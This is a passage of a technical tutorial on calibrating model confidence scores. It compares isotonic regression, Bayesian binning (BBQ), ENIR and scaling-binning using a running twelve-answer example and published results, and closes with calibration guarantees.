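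Decisions on the calibration set improve too. A user who releases answers with an output above 0.8 now releases only the top three, all of them right, and withholds four right answers, for a total penalty of 4. No threshold on the raw scores gives a lower penalty on these twelve answers. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil note that this holds for any choice of penalties.

These gains are not guaranteed on new data. Berta and colleagues take the hull result as reassurance that isotonic regression preserves the quality of the original ranking, which is true for the answers used in the fit. But if accuracy really does rise from 0.88 to 0.93, giving those scores the same output discards a correct ordering, which can lower the AUROC on new answers.

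### Zeros and ones at the ends

Isotonic regression outputs exactly 1 at the top of the scale whenever the highest-scoring calibration answer is right, because no other label can lower that output. Similarly, it outputs exactly 0 at the bottom whenever the lowest-scoring answer is wrong. In the example, the output of 0 is based on one label and the output of 1 on three.

Collecting more labels doesn't make the top block's output more reliable. The block contains every answer scored above the highest-scoring wrong one. If answers near the top are right 90% of the time, it will contain nine answers on average, whether the calibration set has 1,000 answers or 100,000. A larger set does make the block a smaller share of the data.

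Isotonic regression is quite likely to give a wrong test answer an output of 1, which makes the log-loss infinite. Suppose the test set is as large as the calibration set and no scores are tied. The highest-scoring wrong answer in the two sets combined is equally likely to be in either. If it is in the test set, it gets an output of 1 as long as the next calibration answer below it is right. With 90% accuracy among the highest-scoring answers, the chance of an infinite log-loss is about 0.45, however large the two sets are. Right answers that get an output of 0 add to the risk.

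The quickest remedy is to clip the outputs, for example to between 0.01 and 0.99. The log-loss is then finite, but it depends on an arbitrary limit. A wrong answer at the upper limit has a loss of 4.6 if that limit is 0.99 and 6.9 if it is 0.999. The Laplace correction uses the size of the block instead. It changes the example's five outputs to 0.33, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80, which are still in order. However, the correction can put outputs out of order. If a single right answer lies above a block with 90 right out of 100, the correction gives 0.67 for the top answer and 0.89 for the block below it. The researcher then has to merge the two, which gives 91/101, or 0.90.

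Adding two imaginary answers before running PAV, a wrong one above the highest score and a right one below the lowest, avoids this difficulty. In the example, the top three answers get 3/4 instead of 1, and the bottom four get 2/5. The other outputs don't change, and PAV keeps them all in order. The user with a threshold of 0.8 now withholds all twelve answers, which seems reasonable when only three labels support releasing any of them. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (2015) describes Venn-Abers prediction, which uses a related idea and fits isotonic regression twice for each new answer, once with the answer labelled wrong and once with it labelled right.

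Small blocks can also occur away from the ends, especially when either right or wrong answers are rare. Nyberg and Klami ran into this problem when estimating the probability that a visitor to an online shop would buy something. Their extension of isotonic regression limits the width of each output's credible interval, the range that probably contains the true accuracy. Setting a minimum block size is a cruder way to limit this uncertainty.

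### Ties and gaps between scores

Answers with the same score must get the same output, so PAV should start with them in one group. The original 1955 version did this, since it began with a success rate from several trials at each level. If software treats tied answers as separate, the result can depend on how it sorts them.

For instance, suppose that the answers at 0.83 (wrong) and 0.88 (right) had both scored 0.85. If PAV treated them as separate answers in that order, it would assign outputs of 1/2 and 2/3 to the same score. If they started as one group with an accuracy of 1/2, PAV would merge all five answers from 0.80 to 0.93, with an output of 3/5. If a model states only 20 distinct percentages, PAV starts with at most 20 groups, so the fitted map can have at most 20 steps.

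The fit also doesn't assign probabilities to new scores that don't appear in the calibration set. Scores below or above the calibration range usually get the probability of the nearest block. A new answer at 0.40 would then get a probability of 0 because of one wrong answer at 0.55, which is another reason to correct the end blocks first.

There are several ways to assign an output to a score that falls between two blocks. Suppose a new answer has a score of 0.78, which lies between 0.74, where the output is 1/3, and 0.80, where it is 1/2. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel use a step function that changes only at observed scores, so the new answer gets 1/3. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, suggest using the output of the nearest calibration score, which gives 1/2. Linear interpolation between the two scores gives 0.44. With thousands of distinct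 scores, the gaps are tiny and the choice hardly matters.

Interpolation can also join the centres of the blocks with straight lines. This removes the flat stretches and keeps answers within a block in their original order, which may be useful for ranking. But an output is no longer the accuracy of any group of labelled answers, so the calibration set no longer supports it directly. This method also loses the calibration guarantee that Rossellini and colleagues prove, which relies on a limited number of distinct outputs and requires every new score to take the output of an existing block. The plain step function is the safer default for probabilities that users will act on.

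## Can averaging over many binnings remove the choice of bins?

Histogram binning requires choosing the number of bins. Isotonic regression avoids that choice by assuming that accuracy never falls as the score rises. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues introduced Bayesian binning into quantiles (BBQ) in 2015 to avoid both the choice and the assumption. BBQ runs histogram binning many times with different numbers of bins, weights each version by how well it accounts for the correctness labels, and outputs the weighted average.

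### Scoring a binning

BBQ treats each uniform-mass binning as a separate statistical model. Every bin has an unknown true accuracy, and a Beta distribution describes what is known about that accuracy before any labels are observed. The distribution's two parameters, α and β, act like counts of imaginary right and wrong answers. Beta(1,1) is flat, so it makes every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally plausible.

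The score of a binning M is

Score(M) = P(M) × P(labels given M).

The first factor is the prior probability of the binning, which the paper sets to the same value for all of them. The second is the marginal likelihood, the probability of getting exactly the observed labels, averaged over all the accuracies that the prior allows. If bin b holds n_b answers, of which k_b are right and w_b are wrong, the marginal likelihood is the product over the B bins of

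[Γ(N′/B) / Γ(n_b + N′/B)] × [Γ(k_b + α_b) / Γ(α_b)] × [Γ(w_b + β_b) / Γ(β_b)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(k + 1) = k! for whole numbers k. The prior parameters are α_b = (N′/B)p_b and β_b = (N′/B)(1 − p_b), where p_b is the midpoint of the bin's score interval and N′ = 2. The prior thus adds two imaginary answers, split evenly among the B bins, and counts a fraction p_b of each bin's share as right.

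The calibrated probability for a new answer is

Σ Score(M_i) × (output of M_i) / Σ Score(M_i),

where each binning's output is its bin's accuracy, smoothed with the same imaginary answers. The smoothing is very light. With ten bins, a bin with a midpoint of 0.95 and 20 right answers out of 20 outputs 0.9995, compared with 0.95 under the Laplace correction.

The number of bins runs from a tenth of the cube root of n to ten times the cube root, which is 1 to 100 bins for 1,000 labelled answers. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues based this range on older results for equal-width bins, and only conjectured that the same rate is right for uniform-mass bins. They also describe an optional step that ranks the binnings by score and keeps the top ones, stopping where the drop to the next score becomes negligible.

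### Why needless bins lower the score

The formula has no explicit penalty for using many bins. The penalty comes from the averaging over accuracies, and it is easiest to see with a flat prior and labels that arrive one at a time. After k right answers out of n in a bin, the model gives the next answer a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being right, which is the Laplace correction again. Multiplying together the probabilities of the labels that actually occurred gives the bin's marginal likelihood,

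k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!.

Each bin's accuracy estimate starts at 1/2 and uses no data from neighbouring bins. Splitting a bin therefore means estimating the same accuracy twice, unless the two halves differ in accuracy. In the three-bin version of the running example, the upper two bins each have three right answers out of four. Each contributes a factor of 1/20, for a product of 1/400, whereas a single bin with six right out of eight would contribute 1/252.

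The penalty grows with the size of the calibration set. If 800 answers are right 75% of the time in both the lower and the upper half, one bin gets about 13 times the weight of two. If the halves are right 70% and 80% of the time, two bins get about 16 times the weight of one. With 8,000 answers and the same 70% and 80%, that ratio exceeds 10²¹. For large calibration sets, the weights can therefore concentrate on very few binnings, and BBQ behaves more like a method for selecting B than like an average.

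### The twelve answers again

The calculation below uses one, two and three bins, with a flat Beta(1,1) prior in every bin. This simplifies the paper's prior, which depends on the scores and on B.

| Bins | Right answers in each bin | Marginal likelihood | Weight | Output at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 12 | 0.000097 | 0.22 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 2 of 6, 5 of 6 | 0.000227 | 0.51 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 1 of 4, 3 of 4, 3 of 4 | 0.000125 | 0.28 | 0.667 |

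The weights add up to 1.01 because of rounding. The averaged output is 0.41 for the four lowest-scoring answers, 0.50 for the answers at 0.80 and 0.83, and 0.69 for all answers scored 0.88 or higher. These outputs are cautious, which is appropriate with so few labels. A user with a threshold of 0.8 would withhold all twelve answers.

With the paper's own prior, the weights become 0.53, 0.44 and 0.04. That prior sets expected accuracy equal to the raw scores, so the wrong answers among the high scores greatly reduce the weight on the narrower bins. But the output for a score of 0.90 barely changes, to 0.70.

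Stopping at three bins affects the result. The paper's range would allow up to twelve bins here, one for each answer. With a flat prior, the twelve-bin binning has a marginal likelihood of (1/2)¹² = 0.000244, higher than any in the table, because seven right answers out of twelve is close to what coin tosses would give. With the paper's prior it also scores highest of the four, and its outputs are 0.98 at 0.90 and 0.13 at 0.93, which is close to memorizing the labels. The range reaches one answer per bin only when n is below 32, so this is a reason not to use BBQ on tiny calibration sets but is little evidence about larger ones.

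### How BBQ performed

Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues first tested BBQ on simulated data with 1,000 training and 1,000 test cases. An oval boundary separated the two classes, so a support vector machine restricted to a straight-line boundary could not rank the cases at all. The table gives that classifier's results. RMSE is the square root of the Brier score.

| Calibrator | AUROC | RMSE | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
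| None (raw scores) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Platt scaling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Histogram binning | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Most of the improvement came from dropping the ordering assumption, which plain histogram binning doesn't make either. Averaging added a small further improvement, mainly in ECE. When the classifier could fit a curved boundary and ranked the cases almost perfectly, BBQ and isotonic regression had the same RMSE (0.08) and ECE (0.00).

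The ECE of 0.35 for isotonic regression is odd. The paper attributes it to the broken ordering assumption, but each isotonic output is the accuracy of a block of cases, and that accuracy should stay roughly right for new cases from the same source. A wrong assumption about order should reduce sharpness more than it harms calibration.

The paper then compared the methods on 30 public datasets, using logistic regression, support vector machines and naive Bayes as the classifiers. BBQ ranked significantly better than histogram binning, Platt scaling and isotonic regression on both ECE and maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. On RMSE it beat histogram binning and Platt scaling but did not differ significantly from isotonic regression. These results are average ranks, which don't show how large the improvements were. None of the classifiers was a language model. Guo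 and colleagues later compared BBQ with temperature scaling on neural networks.

### The binnings that BBQ leaves out

BBQ averages only over uniform-mass binnings, although Guo and colleagues describe it as averaging over all possible binnings. For the twelve answers, a bin of four and a bin of eight would have a marginal likelihood of 0.000198, compared with 0.000125 for three equal bins, but BBQ leaves out this split because the bins are unequal. Including binnings with more bins doesn't help much if accuracy changes suddenly at a score that falls between the quantile cuts.

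*Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) describes an earlier method that covers every binning. It uses dynamic programming, which builds the answer from shorter stretches of the sorted scores, either to select the best binning or to average over all of them. The averaging takes time proportional to the square of the number of cases, which Naeini and Cooper consider impractical beyond a couple of thousand cases. On small datasets, they found that it performed much like BBQ, so BBQ's restriction to equal bins may make little difference in practice.

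Averaging produces more distinct outputs because different binnings cut the scores in different places. Together, the cuts for one to ten bins divide the sorted answers into as many as 32 groups. *A nonparametric Bayesian method of translating machine learning scores to probabilities* accepts BBQ's overall accuracy but argues that the granularity and range of its outputs can still be improved substantially.

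Repeated scores remove much of this benefit. The implementation in *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, merges quantile cuts that fall on the same score, so many values of B can lead to the same binning. Duplicate binnings also get extra weight in the average unless the software removes them.

### Averaging over nearly ordered maps

BBQ ignores the order of the bins. If two neighbouring bins have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.75, nothing in the method treats the drop as suspicious, even though most confidence scores worth calibrating rank answers at least fairly well. Isotonic regression goes to the other extreme and forbids any drop. The ensemble of near-isotonic regressions (ENIR), by Naeini and Cooper, lies between the two. It chooses outputs g₁, …, gₙ to minimize

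½ Σ (y_i − g_i)² + λ Σ max(g_i − g_{i+1}, 0).

The second sum adds the drops from one answer to the next, and λ sets how heavily to penalize them. At λ = 0, the outputs are the labels. When λ is large enough, no drops remain and the result is ordinary isotonic regression.

A modified version of PAV finds the solutions for all values of λ in one run. As λ increases, outputs on either side of a drop move towards each other at a constant rate. When two neighbouring groups meet, they merge and never separate. ENIR keeps the solution at each merge and discards the one at λ = 0.

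The twelve answers give just two solutions after λ = 0:

| λ | Outputs, from the lowest score to the highest |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0, 0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0.50, 0.50, 0.75, 0.75, 0.50, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2/3 | 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.50, 0.50, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 1, 1, 1 |

The second row is the isotonic fit. ENIR weights the solutions with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a high likelihood and penalizes each fitted parameter, here each bin. In its usual form, the weight is proportional to

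likelihood × n^(−number of bins / 2).

The solution at λ = 1/2 has seven bins and a likelihood of 0.0198, while the isotonic fit has five bins and a likelihood of 0.0055. The penalty for the extra bins outweighs the better fit, so the solution at λ = 1/2 gets a weight of 0.23 and the isotonic fit gets 0.77. A score of 0.90 maps to 0.69, the same as with BBQ, and a score of 0.93 maps to 0.63. The average keeps a small part of the drop that isotonic regression removes completely. But averaging can't correct the estimates of 0 for the lowest answer and 1 for the top three, because every solution on the path gives those same values.

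Leathart and Polaczuk (2020) explain in *Temporal Probability Calibration* that the weighting is meant to prevent the overfitting caused by dropping strict order. With twelve labels, it only partly prevents this overfitting.

### How ENIR performed

The fullest account of ENIR, *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* (Pakdaman Naeini and Cooper, 2017), repeats the simulation with the oval boundary. For the straight-line classifier, ENIR and BBQ both had an ECE of 0.05, and their RMSEs were 0.38 and 0.39 respectively. The paper then uses 40 public datasets, which range from 42 to 581,012 cases, with a median of 1,861. The table shows each method's average rank, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

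| Classifier and measure | Isotonic regression | BBQ | ENIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, RMSE | 1.925 | 2.625 | 1.450 |
| Logistic regression, ECE | 2.125 | 1.975 | 1.900 |
| Support vector machine, RMSE | 1.850 | 2.475 | 1.675 |
| Support vector machine, ECE | 2.075 | 2.025 | 1.900 |
| Naive Bayes, RMSE | 2.200 | 2.375 | 1.425 |
| Naive Bayes, ECE | 2.475 | 2.075 | 1.450 |

ENIR has the best rank in every row. On RMSE, its lead over BBQ is significant for all three classifiers, and its lead over isotonic regression is significant for all except the support vector machine. On ECE, its lead is significant only for naive Bayes.

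BBQ ranks ahead of isotonic regression on ECE but behind it on RMSE with all three classifiers. The paper doesn't test those differences for significance, but the pattern suggests that BBQ's outputs are slightly better calibrated and less sharp. These results give a researcher who cares about the Brier score little reason to prefer BBQ to plain isotonic regression.

ENIR reduced ECE by 59% to 77% and RMSE by 18% to 31% compared with the raw scores of the support vector machine (95% confidence intervals for the average change). For logistic regression, which was already better calibrated, the reductions were 15% to 39% and 2% to 12%. AUROC didn't change significantly for any classifier. However, the experiments fitted the calibrators on the same data as the classifiers. Scores on training data are often too good, so the comparison might come out differently with held-out labels.

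Pakdaman Naeini and Cooper also tested ELiTE, a related ensemble that averages maps made of connected straight lines instead of steps, so its outputs vary continuously with the score. The median differences from ENIR were below 0.01 on every measure, but the ELiTE experiments took 30 to 35 hours per classifier, compared with about 4 for ENIR. The smoother outputs seem to have improved accuracy very little on these datasets.

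### No guarantee for the average

Neither BBQ nor ENIR has a finite-sample guarantee. The BBQ paper conjectures that BBQ improves calibration without reducing AUROC but leaves the proof to future work, as the ENIR papers do for ENIR.

Averaging makes such a proof harder, because an average of calibrated maps need not be calibrated. Suppose answers in the lower half of the scores are right 25% of the time and those in the upper half 75% of the time. A single-bin map that outputs 0.50 and a two-bin map that outputs 0.25 and 0.75 are both calibrated. Their equally weighted average outputs 0.375 and 0.625, which is wrong for both halves. More labels would remove the error by shifting the weight to the two-bin map, but a guarantee for a given n would have to bound how much weight can remain on the single-bin map. With a single histogram, a researcher can at least count the labels in each bin and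 calculate the standard error of its output.

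## Can fitting a curve before binning reduce the data needed?

Histogram binning needs many labels because it estimates each bin's accuracy separately, while Platt scaling needs few because it uses all the labels to fit the same two parameters. Kumar and colleagues combined the two in the scaling-binning calibrator, which first fits a parametric curve and then gives every answer in a bin the average of that bin's fitted probabilities. This takes fewer labels than histogram binning when the fitted curve is close to the truth, but an inaccurate curve produces inaccurate averages.

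### Averaging the curve instead of the labels

The method splits the calibration set into three parts:

1. Fit a parametric map g, such as Platt scaling, on the first part.
2. Apply g to the scores in the second part and cut the results into B uniform-mass bins.
3. Apply g to the scores in the third part and compute the mean fitted probability in each bin. A new answer gets the mean of the bin it falls into.

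Only the first step uses correctness labels, so the other two could run on ungraded answers, which cost much less to collect. Kumar and colleagues used the same data for all three steps in their experiments because this worked better than splitting it, but their theorem applies only when the data is split.

Twelve answers are too few to split, so the example uses all of them in every step. Fitting Platt scaling by log-loss gives a close to 1 and b close to −1.5, which lowers every logit by about 1.5. The fitted probabilities rise from 0.21 for the lowest score to 0.96 for the highest. The table compares the average fitted probability in each bin with the average label, which histogram binning uses. The last column uses isotonic regression as the curve instead of Platt scaling.

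| Scores in the bin | Correct | Histogram binning | Scaling-binning, Platt curve | Scaling-binning, isotonic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55–0.74 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.80–0.90 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.93–0.99 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Kumar and colleagues fit the curve by minimizing squared error instead of log-loss, which would change the Platt outputs here by no more than 0.02. The Platt version assigns different confidences to the upper two bins, while histogram binning assigns 0.75 to both because each has three right answers out of four. On the twelve answers, the Platt version has a Brier score of 0.202, and histogram binning has 0.1875, the lowest possible score with these bins.

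### Where the noise goes

In a bin of ten answers with a true accuracy of 0.8, the average of the labels has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) = 0.126. If the fitted probabilities in the bin are spread evenly over a range of 0.08, from 0.76 to 0.84, their standard deviation is 0.08/√12 = 0.023. The average of ten of them is then typically within 0.023/√10 = 0.007 of the curve's true mean in that bin. Averaging labels would take 3,000 answers in the bin to be as precise.

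More bins reduce this averaging error further, because each bin then covers a narrower range of fitted probabilities. Histogram binning doesn't benefit in this way, because it averages labels, which are 0 or 1 however narrow the bin is.

The curve is still an estimate from noisy labels. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the average squared error due to noise is roughly the number of fitted values times the variance of a label, divided by n. Histogram binning fits B values and Platt scaling fits two, so a Platt curve is about as noisy as a histogram with two bins, which is still a lot of noise when there is very little data. If the grader had marked the answer at 0.70 as right, the lowest output of the Platt version would have risen by 0.17, from 0.31 to 0.48, compared with a rise of 0.25 for histogram binning.

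The advantage of scaling-binning over histogram binning grows with the number of bins. In the simple case behind the cube-root rule, accuracy rises evenly from 0 to 1 across the answers. If a two-parameter curve can match that rise exactly, then with 1,000 labelled answers and ten bins, the total squared error (noise plus blurring) is about 0.0025 for histogram binning and 0.0012 for scaling-binning. With 50 bins, the errors are about 0.0084 and 0.0004. The cube-root rule doesn't apply to scaling-binning, because extra bins reduce the blurring without adding noise.

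Kumar and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation where the true accuracies followed the kind of curve they fitted. With 2,000 calibration examples, increasing the number of bins from 5 to 20 raised the squared calibration error of histogram binning by a factor of 3.7 but hardly changed that of scaling-binning.

### The theorem

Let the calibration error, CE, be the square root of the average squared gap between an output and the actual accuracy of the answers that receive it. Theorem 4.1 of Kumar and colleagues concerns the split version of the method. For any allowed chance of failure δ there is a constant c such that, if

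n ≥ c (B log B + log B / ε²),

then with probability at least 1 − δ

CE(scaling-binning)² ≤ 2 × (the lowest CE² of any curve in the family) + ε².

Ignoring logarithms and constants, fitting a curve before binning needs about B + 1/ε² answers, where B is the number of bins, to come within ε of the lowest calibration error the family of curves allows. Histogram binning needs about B/ε² answers to reach a calibration error of ε. With ε = 0.05, these formulas give 500 answers versus 40,000 for 100 bins, and 410 versus 4,000 for 10 bins.

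The theorem assumes that calibration and future answers are independent draws from the same distribution. It also places several conditions on the family of curves:

- Each curve has a fixed, finite number of parameters and never gives two different scores the same output.
- A small change in the parameters changes the outputs only a little.
- One setting of the parameters is best, and the fitted values approach it as the data grows.
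- The loss is a smooth function of the parameters (twice differentiable, with a proper minimum at the best setting).

Platt scaling on logits normally meets these conditions, provided that its slope a is not zero.

The theorem's main weakness is the constant c, which depends on the family of curves and the distribution of the data. Kumar and colleagues list a version with explicit constants as future work. Researchers can therefore use the theorem to see how the need for data grows, but not to determine whether 500 answers are enough. The factor of 2 matters less because it comes from an inequality in the proof. With unlimited data, binning a curve never increases its calibration error.

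The bound also doesn't guarantee good calibration if every curve in the family fits badly. Gupta and Ramdas point out that for some distributions, every curve that maps different scores to different outputs is badly calibrated, so a curve nearly as good as the best one is also badly calibrated.

### Why bins hide the error of a curve

Kumar and colleagues bin the curve, even though it already has little noise and binning blurs it, because nobody can measure the calibration error of a continuous map without further assumptions. If almost every answer gets its own output, no output has enough test answers to check it against, and estimates from the usual bins can miss very large errors.

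Suppose a map gives outputs spread evenly from 0.49 to 0.51, and all the answers below 0.50 are right while all those above it are wrong. A bin that covers the whole range has a mean output of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.50, so its measured error is zero, but every output is off by at least 0.5. Narrower bins would reveal this, but the same pattern could occur inside each one. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any choice of bins and any continuous, one-to-one score, some distribution has a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49.

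That distribution is contrived, but with unlimited test data, the binned value is a lower bound on the true error for any distribution. Grouping outputs can cancel gaps between confidence and accuracy but can't add to them, so splitting the bins further never lowers the value.

Kumar and colleagues checked how much this matters on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fitted Platt scaling to an image classifier's top predictions on 20,000 images, chose uniform-mass bins on another 5,000, and measured the error on the remaining 25,000. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues used, the calibration error appeared to be about 0.02. Finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. On CIFAR-10, a smaller set of photographs in ten classes, they found a similar rise in CE, but the ECE results were inconclusive because the test set was smaller and the classifier was 93%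 accurate.

A binned calibrator avoids the problem, since each of its B outputs gets its own group of test answers.

Binning can also lower the true calibration error. In another simulation, Kumar and colleagues randomly set the true accuracy at each score to either 0.02 above or 0.02 below a Platt curve. Plain Platt scaling was then wrong by about 0.02 at every score, but these differences averaged out within each bin. With ten bins and 3,000 examples, scaling-binning had about a fifth of the squared calibration error of the curve it started from. It provides no more information about individual answers than the curve does, but each of its outputs only has to match the average accuracy of a larger group, which is easier to get right.

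### Estimating the error that remains

Even with B outputs, test labels are noisy, and the noise pushes the estimate up. Take m test answers, of which m_b receive the output p_b, and let q_b be the fraction of those that are right. The plug-in estimate of the squared calibration error is

Σ (m_b / m) × (p_b − q_b)².

If a bin's output is exactly right at 0.8 and ten test answers fall in it, q_b will still miss 0.8 by 0.126 on average (in the root-mean-square sense). The plug-in estimate counts this as miscalibration. The debiased estimate, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, subtracts the amount that noise is expected to add:

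Σ (m_b / m) × [(p_b − q_b)² − q_b(1 − q_b) / (m_b − 1)].

If seven of the ten answers are right, the squared gap is 0.010 and the correction is 0.21/9 = 0.023, so the bin contributes −0.013 before weighting. If all ten are right, it contributes 0.040. For a perfectly calibrated output, these contributions average to zero over many test sets.

Kumar and colleagues proved how many test answers each estimate needs to come within 50% of the true squared error E². With B bins, the plug-in estimate needs on the order of B/E² answers, because each bin adds a bias of about 1/m, where m is the number of test answers, and these biases add up. The debiased estimate needs on the order of √B/E², because its remaining errors are as likely to be negative as positive and largely cancel across bins. For 100 bins, the debiased estimate therefore needs a tenth as many answers, ignoring constants and logarithmic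 factors. The result requires every output to receive at least half of an equal share of the answers, which is why the method uses uniform-mass bins. With a fixed number of bins and a very large test set, the two estimates are about equally good.

The correction also helps interpret the ImageNet result. Finer bins reveal real error, but they also add noise because each bin contains fewer test answers. With 100 bins, 25,000 test answers and accuracies near 0.8, the plug-in estimate would be about 0.025 even for a perfectly calibrated map. If the real error were 0.02, this noise would raise the estimate to 0.03, so it would not explain an error of 0.04.

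The method used to estimate calibration error can change which calibrator a researcher picks. On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues looked for the calibrator with the lowest Brier score among those they were confident had a calibration error below 0.015. They could use 100 bins with the debiased estimate but only 15 with the plug-in estimate, and using 15 made the Brier score 13% higher. With ten bins, the debiased estimate was not clearly more accurate than the plug-in estimate, though it avoided the largest errors.

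A debiased estimate alone doesn't show how uncertain it is. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) works out the estimate's distribution for large test sets and uses it to derive confidence intervals, accounting for the fact that the true squared error can't be negative. For the ECE, which uses absolute gaps, Kumar and colleagues use simulated noise to correct the bias. This worked well in their experiments, but they have no proof for it.

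### The image experiments of 2019

Kumar and colleagues compared scaling-binning with histogram binning on the same two image collections, using 1,000 calibration examples. For scaling-binning, they fitted a Platt curve. On CIFAR-10, they calibrated each of the ten classes separately, and scaling-binning with 100 bins per class had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning. On ImageNet, they calibrated only the top prediction, and scaling-binning with 100 bins had about one-fifth the error of histogram binning.

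Those comparisons make scaling-binning look better than it would with fewer bins. Splitting 1,000 examples into 100 bins leaves ten labels in each, while the cube-root rule suggests about ten bins in total. On ImageNet, scaling-binning and histogram binning had similar errors with one or five bins, and scaling-binning had lower error with ten or more. For top predictions on CIFAR-10, histogram binning was better with few bins, and scaling-binning was better only with more than 30. Kumar and colleagues advise trying both methods when the number of bins is small.

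A fairer test lets each method use the number of bins that works best for it. Among calibrators with a calibration error of at most 0.02 on CIFAR-10, the best scaling-binning version had a Brier score 9% lower than the best histogram. This gain is useful but much smaller than the headline figures. Results from image classifiers of that period may also be a poor guide to the confidence scores of current language models.

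### When the curve is wrong

Low variance does not remove bias, so a small spread in the fitted values is not evidence that the curve is accurate. If the curve passes through 0.80 where the true accuracy is 0.60, the average of ten fitted values will be very close to 0.80, and the average of 10,000 will be closer still.

Label averages have the opposite problem, so which method is better depends on how many labels each bin holds. If the curve is off by d in a bin with accuracy p, label averages become more accurate once the bin holds more than

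p(1 − p) / d²

answers, ignoring the noise in the curve. For p = 0.8 and an error of 0.05, that is 64 answers. For an error of 0.02, it is 400.

Gupta and Ramdas observed such a reversal on their credit-default data. They trained a classifier on 10,000 cases and fitted Platt scaling on another 5,000. They then formed ten uniform-mass bins from n further cases and compared two outputs on those same bins, the average fitted probability and the average label. They repeated this on 100 random draws of calibration and test cases.

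| Calibration cases | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Averaging fitted values was nearly the best of all the methods tested |
| 3,000 | About equal for errors above 0.05, but averaging labels was more often within smaller margins |
| 7,000 | Averaging labels was better |

With ten bins, each bin gets 100 labels from 1,000 cases and 700 from 7,000. If a bin's true default rate is 0.2, the standard error of its label average is 0.04 with 100 labels and 0.015 with 700. A curve that was typically off by 0.02 or 0.03 would produce the observed pattern.

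At n = 1,000, the fitted values had an advantage because the curve was fitted to 5,000 labels that n does not count and the histogram's outputs never used. Gupta and Ramdas also ran a more even test, with 1,000 cases for fitting Platt scaling and another 1,000 for binning, so each kind of average used 1,000 labels. Averaging fitted values still did well.

### Which curve to fit

A more flexible curve reduces the bias at the cost of some extra noise. One option is beta calibration, which *CalArena* writes as

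σ(a ln s − b ln(1 − s) + c).

When a = b, this is Platt scaling on logits. If a and b differ, the curve can bend differently near 0 and near 1, which may help with a language model whose scores are mostly close to 1. The curve has three parameters, so by the earlier rule of thumb it's about as noisy as a histogram with three bins.

The curve can also be fitted by isotonic regression. Kranzlein and colleagues did this for two models that tag words, one with grammatical categories and one with meanings. The table gives the root-mean-square calibration error when a single calibration map was used for all the tags, with ten bins in every case.

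| Calibrator | Grammar tagger | Meaning tagger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0167 | 0.0330 |
| Histogram binning | 0.0047 | 0.0086 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0024 | 0.0130 |
| Scaling-binning with isotonic regression | 0.0065 | 0.0144 |

Scaling-binning was the worst of the three calibrators on both models, but when Kranzlein and colleagues fitted separate maps to groups of tags, it had the lowest error on the grammar tagger. Their error estimates for plain isotonic regression may be too low, because they interpolated between its steps and then measured the error of the continuous map in ten bins.

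Fitting isotonic regression before binning probably helps little, because its outputs are already label averages, and averaging them over a bin mostly averages the same labels again. In the example, the lowest bin contains two complete isotonic blocks, so its output is 0.25 with or without the curve. The outputs of the other two bins change only because one block straddles the boundary between them. Theorem 4.1 doesn't apply, because isotonic regression has no fixed number of parameters and gives many scores the same output.

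*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) includes scaling-binning among its calibrators and describes it as a step-shaped approximation that keeps the overall trend of the fitted curve. For a language model, its usefulness depends on how well a simple curve fits the relation between score and accuracy. A researcher can check this by plotting the average label in each of a few large bins against the fitted curve. If the averages differ from the curve by much more than their standard errors, averaging labels is safer. If they agree with it, the curve allows finer bins than the labels alone could support.

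## What can be guaranteed that temperature and Platt scaling cannot?

Histogram binning can be guaranteed to produce outputs within a known distance of the true accuracy. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning it holds whatever the relation between score and accuracy, as long as calibration answers and future answers are drawn independently from the same distribution. Temperature and Platt scaling cannot have a useful guarantee of this kind. Even Theorem 4.1 of Kumar and colleagues, which covers binned curves, bounds the error only relative to the best curve in a family, and that curve may be badly wrong.

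### Marginal and conditional calibration

No finite calibration set can make a calibrator perfectly calibrated, because even the overall accuracy is only an estimate. A guarantee therefore needs two numbers, the error ε that it allows and the chance α that it fails. Gupta and Ramdas distinguish two versions. Let h(s) be the calibrator's output for score s. A calibrator is marginally calibrated at level (ε, α) if, for every distribution,

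P( |P(y = 1 given h(s)) − h(s)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α,

where the outer probability covers both the draw of the calibration set and the draw of a new answer. It is conditionally calibrated at level (ε, α) if, with probability at least 1 − α over the calibration set alone, every one of its outputs is within ε of the true accuracy.

Suppose a calibrator outputs 0.2 for 90% of answers and 0.8 for the rest, and the true accuracies are 0.3 and 0.6. Its error is 0.1 for 90% of answers, so on this distribution it meets the marginal condition at (0.1, 0.1). The conditional version requires an ε of at least 0.2, because it limits the error at every output, however rare. A user who releases only high-confidence answers sees only the 0.8 outputs, so they need the conditional version. The conditional version also implies the marginal one and, whenever it holds, keeps the ECE at or below ε.

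### Why one-to-one maps have no such guarantee

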